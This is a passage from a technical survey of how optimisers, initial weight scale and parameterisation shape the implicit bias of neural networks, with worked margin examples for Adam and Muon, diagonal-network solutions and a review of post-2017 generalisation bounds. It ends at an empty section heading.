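For two inputs, the Fourier coefficients of β are (β1 + β2)/√2 and (β1 − β2)/√2. On the data point (1, 2), the β with margin 1 and the smallest penalty is (1/3, 1/3), because only its first coefficient is nonzero. So a convolutional network of depth two tends towards the direction (1, 1), while a fully connected one tends towards (1, 2). If each layer multiplies every input by its own weight, the same argument gives an l_(2/L) penalty on β itself, and the direction at depth two is (0, 1). Changing the architecture can therefore have as large an effect as changing the optimiser.

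Beyond depth two, the penalty is not convex, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point. At depth three, β = (−1, 1) is also a stationary point of the convolutional problem. It has margin 1 and uses only the second Fourier coefficient, but its penalty is about twice that of (1/3, 1/3).

The proofs assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. The convolutional result also requires full-length filters, since the short filters used in practical networks can change the bias. Under similar assumptions, Gunasekar and colleagues' paper on optimisation geometry covers the factorised matrices UUᵀ of the nuclear-norm conjecture. With the exponential loss, the limit is a stationary point of a problem whose optimum has the smallest nuclear norm. This result does not require tiny initial weights.

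### Non-linear networks

A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^k. ReLU networks without offsets or skip connections have this property, with k equal to the depth. Dividing the smallest margin by ‖w‖^k gives a normalised margin that does not depend on the scale of the weights.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens to this quantity once the exponential loss, summed over the examples, falls below 1. At that point the network classifies every training example correctly. They replaced the smallest margin with ln(1/loss), which is nearly the same when the margins are large, and proved that under gradient flow

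ln(1/loss) / ‖w‖_2^k

never decreases. The loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit, roughly as (ln t)^(1/k).

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved the same for steepest descent in every norm, again with infinitely small steps. They compare each step with lengthening the current weights. By homogeneity, lengthening w by 1% raises every margin by about k%. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast over the same distance, so ln(1/loss) grows by at least k% for every 1% that ‖w‖ can grow, and the ratio of ln(1/loss) to ‖w‖^k cannot fall.

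A margin that never decreases may still not reach its maximum. Both papers show that the direction of the weights can approach only stationary points, called KKT points, of the problem of minimising ‖w‖ with every margin at least 1. At a KKT point, no small change in the weights reduces ‖w‖ to first order without violating a margin constraint. Vardi compares reaching a KKT point to finding a point where the gradient is zero, and notes that a KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

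The result also concerns the norm of the weights, which can be hard to translate into a property of the function. For a two-layer ReLU network, a small l_2 norm means that multiplying each unit's incoming norm by its outgoing weight and adding up the products gives a small total. A small l_1 norm means that few units are active and that those units have few incoming connections.

Lyu and Li's theorem for ordinary gradient descent with finite steps requires smooth units, which excludes the ReLU. In their experiments with ReLU networks on MNIST, the normalised margin nevertheless kept rising, even in a network with offsets. With a constant step size, it rose slowly, reaching about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012, with a loss below 10^(−800). Longer training also made the networks more robust, so that an image had to change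 more before the network labelled it differently.

### Adam

Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the current slope of the loss in that weight, step t works as follows:

1. Update the average slope: m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g.
2. Update the average squared slope: v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g².
3. Correct for the fact that both averages start at zero: m̂ = m/(1 − β₁^t) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂^t).
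4. Change the weight: w ← w − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10^(−8). The stability constant ε prevents division by zero.

In Adam's first step, m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so every weight moves by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. On the data point (1, 2), the weights move along (1, 1). While the gradients change slowly compared with the moving averages, Adam still behaves much like sign descent, which suggests that it should maximise the l_∞ margin.

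The constant ε eventually makes Adam behave like gradient descent with momentum. The slopes go to zero with the loss, and once √v̂ is much smaller than ε, the step is roughly (η/ε)·m̂. On the data point (1, 2), the slopes fall below 10^(−8) when the margin passes about 19. Earlier proofs that Adam maximises the l_2 margin in homogeneous networks apply to this late phase.

Tsilivis and colleagues observed both phases when they trained two-layer networks to distinguish two MNIST digits. With default settings, Adam first raised the l_∞ margin, as sign descent did. The l_∞ margin fell and the l_2 margin slowly rose only after the loss had dropped below about 10^(−7), long after training and test accuracy had settled. The theory without ε therefore describes runs of ordinary length better.

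### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. In its ideal form, it replaces every non-zero singular value of the averaged gradient matrix with 1. If that matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the step is proportional to the identity matrix. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, meaning that the step lowers the loss fastest among all steps whose largest singular value is at most 1.

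Exact singular values are expensive to compute, so the practical algorithm approximates them. For a gradient matrix G:

1. Update the average gradient: M ← 0.95·M + 0.05·G.
2. Mix it with the current gradient: N = 0.95·M + 0.05·G.
3. Divide N by ‖N‖ + ε, where ‖N‖ is the l_2 norm of its entries and ε = 10^(−7). All singular values are now below 1.
4. Apply a polynomial five times that turns each singular value s into 3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵, which brings most of them close to 1. Matrix multiplications are enough for this.
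5. Subtract η times the result from the weights.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, showed that the approximation changes the theoretical limit. Their example is a linear classifier with a 2 × 2 weight matrix, trained on a single data point, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Without momentum, every gradient is a multiple of the data point.

| Version of Muon | First diagonal weight divided by the second, in the limit | Margin maximised |
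|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | Spectral |
| Five iterations, ε = 0 | 0.62 | Neither |
| Five iterations, fixed ε > 0 | 2 | l_2 |

For ε = 0, the normalised singular values are 0.89 and 0.45, and the five iterations change them to 0.69 and 1.11, respectively. This reverses their order, so the result matches neither margin.

When ε > 0, Muon behaves like gradient descent once the gradient is much smaller than ε, for the same reason as Adam. Step 3 then leaves very small singular values, and each of the polynomial's five rounds multiplies them by about 3.4445. This scales them by about 485 in total and preserves their ratios, so the update is gradient descent with a step size of about 485·η/ε. Wu and colleagues proved that Muon therefore reaches the l_2 maximum-margin direction on any separable data, with or without momentum, if η is small enough.

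That condition is so severe that, with the logistic loss and the default ε, their theorem for the version without momentum covers the example only for step sizes below about 2 × 10^(−10). In simulations with the exponential loss and a step size of 0.05, the ratio still approached 2, and larger values of ε got it there sooner. The optimiser again maximises the spectral margin if the number of iterations grows during training and the polynomial is 1.5·s − 0.5·s³, which converges to 1 for every singular value between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues' schedule requires 69 iterations after a million steps. It is an open question whether the standard polynomial can achieve this with a fixed ε.

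### Adam and Muon on smooth networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin theory to non-linear networks trained with these optimisers. (They trace the inspiration for Muon to Path-SGD.) They analysed Adam without ε and Muon with exact singular values. In each case, the weights approach the direction of a KKT point of a maximum-margin problem, with a norm that depends on the optimiser:

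| Optimiser | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|
| Adam | Largest absolute weight (l_∞) |
| Muon on every layer | Largest spectral norm of any layer |
| Muon on matrices, sign descent with momentum on other weights | The larger of the matrices' largest spectral norm and the other weights' l_∞ norm |
| Muon on matrices, Adam on other weights | The same, with the spectral norm multiplied by Adam's step size divided by Muon's |

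The last combination is common in practice, and its implicit bias depends on the ratio of the two step sizes. If Adam's step size is a tenth of Muon's, a spectral norm of 10 counts as much as a single weight of 1 outside the matrices.

The proof shows that momentum stops mattering as the step size decays, because the gradient changes more and more slowly relative to its size, and the average of recent gradients points almost the same way as the current one. For Adam, m̂/√v̂ then approaches +1 or −1 for every weight whose gradient is not negligible.

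The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous and smooth. Squared ReLUs qualify but ordinary ReLUs do not, unless the gradients settle down in a way that did not seem to happen in the MNIST experiments.
- Time is continuous, each gradient uses the whole training set, and there are two classes.
- The step size decays faster than t^(1/k − 1) for a network of order k, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity.
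- The weights converge in direction to a network with a positive margin. For gradient flow this convergence is a theorem, but for Adam and Muon it is an assumption.
- For Adam, β₁ is at most β₂, and every weight has a non-zero slope at the start of training.

The restriction to whole-dataset gradients matters because Adam can have a different bias when it processes examples in batches, as work cited by Gronich and Vardi shows.

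In their experiments, two-layer networks learned to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent reached the largest l_2 margin, sign descent with momentum and Adam reached the largest l_∞ margins, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. The same optimisers led on each margin with ordinary ReLUs, which the theorems do not cover. They set Adam's ε to 10^(−20) to keep it negligible, so these runs test the theory under favourable conditions.

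### What a larger margin implies for test error

For linear classifiers, a larger margin relative to the classifier's norm gives a better generalisation guarantee, but the guarantee also depends on the size of the inputs. Suppose every input has 10,000 entries of +1 or −1, and the first entry always equals the label. The classifier that uses only this entry has norm 1 and margin 1 under both l_1 and l_2. The l_2 bound multiplies the norm by the l_2 length of the inputs, which is 100. The l_1 bound multiplies it by the largest entry, which is 1, and by a factor of about √(ln 10,000) ≈ 3. For the same guarantee, the l_1 bound requires roughly a thousand times fewer examples.

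For other data, the l_2 bound is the smaller one. If every input has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, and there is no simple relationship between that entry's position and the label, the classifier needs a weight of +1 or −1 for each of the 10,000 positions. The weight vector then has an l_2 norm of 100 and an l_1 norm of 10,000, which makes the l_2 bound about 300 times smaller. Knowing which margin an optimiser maximises is therefore useful only if we also know something about the data.

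For non-linear networks the link is even weaker. The optimiser may stop improving at a KKT point with a poor margin, and Vardi says it is unclear whether the known margin bounds are tight enough to explain generalisation with realistic amounts of data. Neyshabur and colleagues had already found in 2017 that test error can fall while the l_2 norm rises relative to the margin.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the link between margin and accuracy more directly. They labelled random inputs with a small, sparse ReLU network and trained wider networks on these examples. Since few weights mattered, coordinate descent should have had the advantage, and more of its runs did generalise well. But these were not always the runs with the largest l_1 margin. They also trained networks with gradient descent until every training example was correct, then switched to coordinate descent. This improved test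 accuracy only marginally, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Switching to sign descent left accuracy about the same or slightly lower. In this task, training before the network fitted the data affected accuracy more than the slow growth of the margin afterwards.

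## How the scale of the initial weights changes the solution

Under the exponential loss, theorists can often describe the final direction of the weights without mentioning where training started, but under the squared loss the solution depends on the starting point. In a network with two or more layers, even the overall size of the initial weights changes which solution gradient descent finds.

Large initial weights need only tiny relative changes to fit the data. The network then behaves like a kernel method (linear regression on fixed features), so theorists call this the kernel or lazy regime. In the rich regime, the initial weights are small and have to grow many times over. The features change as the weights grow, and the solution is often sparse (with few non-zero weights) or of low rank.

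### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compared a network with its linearised version. If f(w, x) is the network's output and w0 the initial weights, the linearised output is

f(w0, x) + ⟨∇f(w0, x), w − w0⟩

where ∇f lists the slope of the output in each weight. This model is linear in the weights but not in the input, and its fixed features are the initial slopes. The network and its linearised version always train alike at first. Training is lazy if they still agree at the end.

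Suppose the output is u² − v², the label is 2, and both weights start at 10. The slopes of the output with respect to u and v are 20 and −20, so raising u by 0.05 and lowering v by 0.05 fits the label and changes the slopes by only 0.5%. If both weights start at 0.1, the slopes are 0.2 and −0.2. Fitting the label in the linearised model would then require moving each weight by 5, fifty times its initial size, and the slopes of the real network change completely over that distance.

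For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues showed that training is lazy when

κ = (distance from initial outputs to labels) · (curvature of the network) / (slope of the network)²

is much smaller than 1. In the example, κ is 0.005 for the large weights and 50 for the small ones. Multiplying the output by a constant c multiplies the curvature by c and the squared slope by c², so κ falls as 1/c if the initial output is zero. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without offsets has the same effect. To keep the initial output at zero, one can give every hidden unit a twin with the opposite outgoing weight.

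Width affects training through the same ratio. As the number of hidden units m grows, training a two-layer network becomes lazy if the network divides its summed output by √m, but not necessarily if it divides by m. Under standard random initialisation, networks become lazy when all their layers grow wider without limit.

Lazy training is easy to analyse, but it performed badly in experiments. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, either normally or with the output scaled up by 10^7 to make training lazy.

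| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did not fit the training images, because the linearised problem was badly conditioned (gradient descent makes very slow progress in some directions). The table therefore does not compare two solutions with zero training error. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Their smaller experiments are easier to interpret. In one, a two-layer network learned from 1,000 examples labelled by a network with three hidden units, and its test loss rose with the initial scale until it matched the linearised model's.

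### A network that can be solved exactly

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition between the two regimes for a diagonal linear network. Srebro was one of the authors. The network computes Σ w_i·x_i, with each weight written as

w_i = u_i² − v_i²

and every u_i and v_i starting at α. All the w_i then start at zero and can become positive or negative. For one training example with inputs a_i and label y, gradient flow has a simple solution:

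1. Let r be the residual, Σ a_i·w_i − y, and let the loss be ½r². Its slope is 2r·a_i·u_i in u_i and −2r·a_i·v_i in v_i.
2. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so u_i = α·e^(s·a_i/2) and v_i = α·e^(−s·a_i/2). The number s is −4 times the accumulated residual and is the same for every i.
3. Subtracting the squares gives w_i = α²·(e^(s·a_i) − e^(−s·a_i)) = 2α²·sinh(s·a_i).
4. Training moves s away from zero until the network fits the label.

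For w1 + 2·w2 = 5, the last step means solving 2α²·(sinh(s) + 2·sinh(2s)) = 5.

| Initial scale α | Final (w1, w2) | l_2 norm | l_1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Approaching 0 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At α = 10, s is only 0.005. For such small values, sinh(z) is almost equal to z, so the solution is proportional to the input (1, 2), as in ordinary linear regression. The weight u_2 moves from 10 to 10.05. At α = 0.1, s is 2.75 and sinh grows almost exponentially, which favours the larger input, and u_2 grows from 0.1 to 1.56.

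### The penalty between l_2 and l_1

The formula for w_i also reveals what gradient flow minimises. Solving it for s gives arcsinh(w_i/2α²) = s·a_i. This is exactly the condition for a minimum, among all solutions that fit the data, of a penalty whose slope in w_i is arcsinh(w_i/2α²). Integrating the slope gives

Q(w) = α² · Σ_i q(w_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

Because Q is convex, the solution is its true minimum. Woodworth and colleagues proved the same result for any number of training examples. When α is large, every w_i/α² is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q is nearly proportional to the squared l_2 norm. When α is tiny, q(z) grows roughly as |z|·ln|z|. The logarithm is nearly the same for all sizeable weights, so Q is nearly proportional to the l_1 norm.

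The l_1 limit can be very hard to reach. For w1 + 2·w2 = 5, α of about 0.03 brings w1 down to 0.05. For w1 + 1.1·w2 = 5, whose two inputs are nearly equal, the same result requires α of about 4 × 10^(−11). In general, α may have to be exponentially small to approximate the l_1 solution, while a moderately large α is enough for the l_2 solution. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why it had been difficult to show the small-initialisation limit clearly in experiments on matrix factorisation.

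Unlike in linear regression, gradient flow here does not find the fit closest to the initial u and v. A penalty based on that distance has the same two limits, but it approaches l_1 much faster as α shrinks.

Whether a small α improves generalisation depends on the data. Suppose only 5 of 10,000 inputs affect the label. Up to constant factors, the l_1 solution needs about 5·ln(10,000) ≈ 46 random Gaussian examples to predict well, while the l_2 solution needs about 10,000. A small α also makes training slow at first, because training starts near the point where all the u_i and v_i are zero. This is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes.

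### Depth and relative scales

Woodworth and colleagues also analysed deeper diagonal networks, with w_i = u_i^D − v_i^D for depth D. For D of at least 3, the solution is

w_i = α^D · [ (1 − s·a_i)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + s·a_i)^(−D/(D−2)) ]

The limits are still the l_2 and l_1 solutions, but networks with more layers approach the l_1 solution much sooner as α shrinks. The solution found for w1 + 2·w2 = 5 was (0.155, 2.42) at depth two with α² = 0.01, and is (0.048, 2.48) at depth three with α³ = 0.01. For the difficult equation w1 + 1.1·w2 = 5, an α of about 0.04 is now enough to bring w1 down to 0.05.

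The l_1 limit at every depth also shows that implicit regularisation differs from weight decay, which on the same network amounts to an l_(2/D) penalty on w. Under the exponential loss, gradient flow does have that l_(2/D) bias in the limit, but the initial scale still matters if training stops earlier. Vardi describes a result in which training stops at a fixed loss, such as 10^(−10), and the bias is still l_2 if the initial weights are large relative to that target.

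The relative sizes of the initial weights also matter. If u_1 and v_1 start at twice the size of u_2 and v_2, the large-α solution of w1 + 2·w2 = 5 is (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2). Shrinking all the initial weights while keeping this ratio still leads to (0, 2.5). But if u_1 and v_1 start at 0.01 and u_2 and v_2 at 0.000001, the second pair never catches up, and gradient flow ends close to (5, 0), which has twice the smallest l_1 norm.

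Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, separated the two layers by replacing each square with a product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. If these start at b and c, then

w_i = (b² + c²) · sinh(s·a_i)

With b = c = 0.1, the solution is again (0.155, 2.42). With b = 1 and c = 0.01, it is (0.81, 2.09), although the product b·c is the same. The second start is a rescaled version of the first, and this rescaling moves gradient flow towards the kernel regime. The same kind of rescaling slowed SGD in the Path-SGD experiments.

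However, *Get rich quick* (2024) derives exact solutions for a minimal model and finds, in theory and experiments, that an imbalance between layers can speed up feature learning when it makes the earlier layers learn faster.

### Step size

Gradient flow keeps each product u_i·v_i fixed at α², but a gradient step of finite size shrinks it. The step multiplies u_i by 1 − x and v_i by 1 + x, where x is 2η times the slope of the loss in w_i, so the product is multiplied by 1 − x². Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) proved in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* that gradient descent and SGD approximately minimise the same penalty as gradient flow, but with α² replaced by the final value of this product, so larger steps act like a smaller initialisation.

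The product can shrink by different amounts for different weights. For w1 + 2·w2 = 5 with α = 0.1 and a step size of 0.02, it falls from 0.01 to about 0.0076 for w1 and 0.0031 for w2. The smaller value means a heavier penalty on w2, the only nonzero weight in the sparse solution (0, 2.5). Gradient descent ends at about (0.19, 2.41), which is further from the sparse solution than the gradient flow solution is.

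In a sparse regression with 20 examples and 30 inputs, three of which mattered, Even and colleagues found that larger steps worsened the test loss of full-batch gradient descent but improved that of SGD. The full-batch gradient was largest for the weights on the inputs that mattered, so those weights received the heaviest penalty. Gradients from single examples were of similar size for all inputs, so SGD shrank the effective initialisation evenly and came closer to the l_1 solution. Both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverges.

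In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) extended the analysis to any depth. They proved that the deviation from the gradient flow penalty is at most proportional to the step size, whereas an earlier result had required exponentially small steps.

### Experiments with non-linear networks

No comparable formula exists for ReLU networks in general, but Woodworth and colleagues found a similar transition in experiments. They trained two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying a standard random initialisation by α and choosing the best step size for each α. Every network reached 100% training accuracy and a loss below 0.00001. The test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, with the hidden layer left random, gave a test error of 2.7%.

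This is cleaner evidence for implicit regularisation than the lazy-training experiments on CIFAR-10, because all the networks fitted the data equally well. Woodworth and colleagues also conclude that the good results of very wide networks trained without a penalty in the 2014 experiments depended on small initial weights.

In a second experiment, networks with one input and 10,000 hidden units fitted a few points on a curve. The fitted function was a series of straight lines between the points when the initial weights were small, and a smooth curve when they were large. The shape of the smooth curve depended on the relative scale of the two layers.

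The standard initialisation, α = 1, lay close to the edge of the kernel regime in all of Woodworth and colleagues' neural network experiments. They suggest that practitioners settled on this scale because it is small enough for networks to generalise well and large enough for them to train easily.

### Initial scale in transformers

Recent experiments have moved to transformers, the architecture behind language models. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers to sort 16 numbers. The trained networks sorted such lists perfectly, but some used both attention layers, while others still worked with the second removed.

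When both layers started with weights of standard deviation 0.01, 26 of 100 networks used both. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 led all 100 to use both, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead led none to. Only the networks that used both layers could also sort much longer lists. In a related task, finding the smallest number, the networks that used one layer did better on long lists. A preference for the simpler solution would therefore have hurt in sorting and helped in finding the smallest number.

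*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual standard deviation of the initial weights, 1/√n for a layer with n inputs, with a smaller one, 1/n. The tests covered language models with up to 1.5 billion weights and mixture-of-experts models with up to 3 billion. In the standard architecture, the smaller scale lowered the validation loss by 0.05 for a model with 0.1 billion weights but by only 0.003 for the largest dense model.

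Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking benefit partly to the layers that normalise signals. These layers add a constant, usually 10^(−5), to the signal's variance and divide the signal by the square root of the sum. With 2,048 inputs and the smaller initial weights, the variance is only about 2.4 × 10^(−7), so the constant makes up most of the sum. They lowered the constant to 10^(−12) and changed the attention layers, which had begun to focus too much on the first word. With both changes, the smaller scale raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 22.5% to 25.0%, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 2.7% to 7.6%. With the usual initial scale, the changes hardly affected the loss. Scales below 1/n made the results worse.

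When training started from the smaller scale, the effective rank of the weight matrices first fell sharply and then rose. This pattern resembles the greedy low-rank learning that Li and colleagues described for matrices. But language models do not fit their training text perfectly, so the improvement may come from better optimisation as well as from training favouring some equally good fits over others.

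*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) also reports that transformers with small initial weights learn rules where others memorise. But its comparisons combine small initial weights with strong weight decay, so they do not isolate the effect of initialisation.

### What an implicit regulariser depends on

Whether small initial weights lead to a sparse solution depends on the network's parameterisation. Azulay and colleagues proved that in a fully connected linear network, gradient flow from vanishingly small weights minimises the l_2 norm of the resulting linear function. The diagonal network can represent the same functions, but gradient flow from equally small weights minimises the l_1 norm instead.

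For some optimisers, one cannot write down the penalty without knowing the initial weights. *Watch Your Step* (2026) studies Adam under the exponential loss and identifies a "fast regime" of learning-rate schedules, in which large early gradients permanently fix the ratios between Adam's average squared gradients, and therefore the relative step sizes of the weights. The paper constructs a dataset on which different initial weights lead to a range of final directions. If Adam minimised the same function of the weights from every start, that function would take the same value for all these directions, so it could not explain which one Adam reaches.

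An implicit regulariser is therefore defined only once the optimiser, its step sizes, the initial weights and the parameterisation are all specified, so saying that gradient descent prefers a small norm is incomplete.

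## Generalisation bounds and large-scale tests of complexity measures after 2017

The 2017 tests left the effect of width unexplained. Some researchers then looked for better bounds, while others trained thousands of networks to find out which measures rise and fall with the generalisation error. A bound is numerically useful if it guarantees an error rate clearly below 1. A measure can rank networks correctly, with lower values for those that generalise better, even if it is a million times too large to guarantee anything.

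### Spectral norms and distance from initialisation

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky replaced the overall l_2 norms of the 2015 bounds with spectral norms. Because spectral norms alone are not enough, a second factor measures how far training moved the weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved a similar bound from PAC-Bayes theory. In the form used by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, it limits the generalisation error to the order of

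(B·d·√H / (γ√m)) · s_1·s_2·…·s_d · √( Σ_k ‖W_k − Z_k‖² / s_k² )

Here B is the largest length of an input, γ the margin, and d and H the depth and width. Layer k has weights W_k, initial weights Z_k and spectral norm s_k. The PAC-Bayes argument runs roughly as follows when all layers have the same spectral norm s, which rescaling can always achieve in a ReLU network:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. The noise in an H × H layer has a spectral norm of about 2σ√H.
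2. To first order, the noise in all d layers together changes the output by at most d·B·s^(d−1)·2σ√H.
3. Classifications with margin γ survive if this change is a small enough fraction of γ. So σ can be of order γ/(d·B·√H·s^(d−1)).
4. The KL term is the squared distance from the initial weights divided by 2σ². Inserting this σ into √(KL/m) gives the formula.

For each layer, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky instead add up how far each unit's weight vector moved. If all H = 1,024 units of a layer move equally far, this sum equals √H·‖W_k − Z_k‖, as in the PAC-Bayes version. If only one unit moves, the sum is 32 times smaller for the same ‖W_k − Z_k‖. When most units move, both bounds contain a factor of √H, so they do not explain why wider networks generalise better.

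### A bound designed to fall with width

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues addressed width directly in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), for networks with one hidden layer. They separated what each hidden unit computes with its initial weights from the change that training makes. For inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, and without constants and logarithms, the bound as given in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* is

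( s(U_0)·‖V‖ + ‖U − U_0‖·‖V‖ + √H ) / √m

where U holds the hidden layer's weights, U_0 their initial values, V the output weights, and s(U_0) is a spectral norm. The factor √H no longer multiplies the distance from initialisation. With 1,000 hidden units, 50,000 examples and ‖U − U_0‖·‖V‖ = 10, the second and third terms contribute 0.19 in total. Multiplying the distance term by √H would give 1.4.

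Measuring the weights' distance from initialisation rather than from zero helps because that distance need not grow with width. Nagarajan and Kolter had found in earlier experiments that it stays level or falls as width increases, while the distance from zero grows as √H, where H is the number of hidden units. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues reported that their bound fell as networks widened, as did test error. But the bound was still too loose to guarantee a low error, and its √(H/m) term, which reaches 1 when there are as many hidden units as examples (m), must eventually make it rise.

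The 2026 bound removes this term and replaces ‖U − U_0‖·‖V‖ with a path norm of the change,

Σ_h |v_h| · ‖u_h − u_h,0‖

which is never larger for a network with one output. If 10,000 hidden units have outgoing weights of 0.01 and training moves only one of them, by a distance of 1, the path norm is 0.01 and the product of norms is 1. The networks for which this bound stayed below 1 had up to 262,144 hidden units, but their tasks were easy: telling the digit 1 from 7, and aeroplanes from cars. Training also stopped once the training error fell below 10%, or after a fixed number of passes, so these networks did not have to fit every example as the 2014 networks did.

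### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter found that the two spectral bounds can grow with the training set size m, even though both have √m in the denominator. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST subsets of different sizes, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as m^(−0.43). But the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. The bounds therefore grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, training on 256 times as many examples reduces the test error by a factor of about 11 and multiplies the bounds by at least 43.

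The pattern is not universal, because the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Still, a bound based on counting weights would at least have changed in the right direction.

### A case where uniform convergence fails

Nearly all these bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error and expected error are close for every predictor in a class at once. Researchers usually responded to the random-label experiments by restricting the class to the predictors that training tends to find. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which this approach fails even when the class contains only those predictors.

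Each of their inputs has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise consists of D Gaussian entries, where D is much larger than m. Each entry has variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise is about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds y·x to its weights for each training example (x, y).

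1. The signal weights become 2m·u. They contribute 4y to the output on every input, old or new.
2. The noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. On a new input they contribute a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(m/D). If D is 10,000 times m, this is 0.32, too little to overturn the signal, so the expected error is almost zero.
3. On a training input, the noise vector matches its own copy in the sum and contributes about 32y. The output is then about 36y.
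4. If the noise part of that input changes sign and its label stays the same, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong.

The classifier therefore gets every example wrong in a reversed copy of its own training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small share δ of training sets, but these must be the same sets for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound holds on both the original and the reversed copy for at least half of all training sets. It must then allow for a classifier whose error is 100% on the reversed set but almost zero in expectation, so it can be no smaller than about 1.

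Norm bounds fail here too. With m examples, the weights have norm 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin γ is about 36. The main term of the linear margin bound is the norm times the length divided by γ√m, so it is about 0.94 before constants, however many examples there are.

Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar result with a ReLU network of 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two classes that lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training points.

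The argument's proponents acknowledge two limits. First, it concerns two-sided bounds, which restrict how far the training error can be above the expected error as well as below it, although the proponents show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same examples. Second, it does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

Two replies from 2020 use these openings. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned classifier with a simpler surrogate. In the linear example, the surrogate could be the classifier without its noise weights. Uniform convergence applies to the surrogate, and a separate calculation, like step 2 above, bounds the difference between the two classifiers on new inputs. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study a noisy linear regression in which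 the smallest-norm fit predicts well. They confirm that two-sided uniform convergence cannot explain this, but show that a guarantee restricted to predictors with zero training error can. Such a guarantee excludes any pairing of a classifier with a dataset it gets wrong. Norms can therefore still explain generalisation in some cases where the usual bounds fail.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that no bound for overparameterised models can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error across all distributions. Suppose, for example, that a network fits its training set. Its predictions on all other inputs could be right, or they could be wrong. A bound computed from the network and the training set has the same value in both cases, so if it is valid in the second, it is far too loose in the first.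 A tight bound therefore needs some assumption about which distributions occur in practice.

### Ranking thousands of networks

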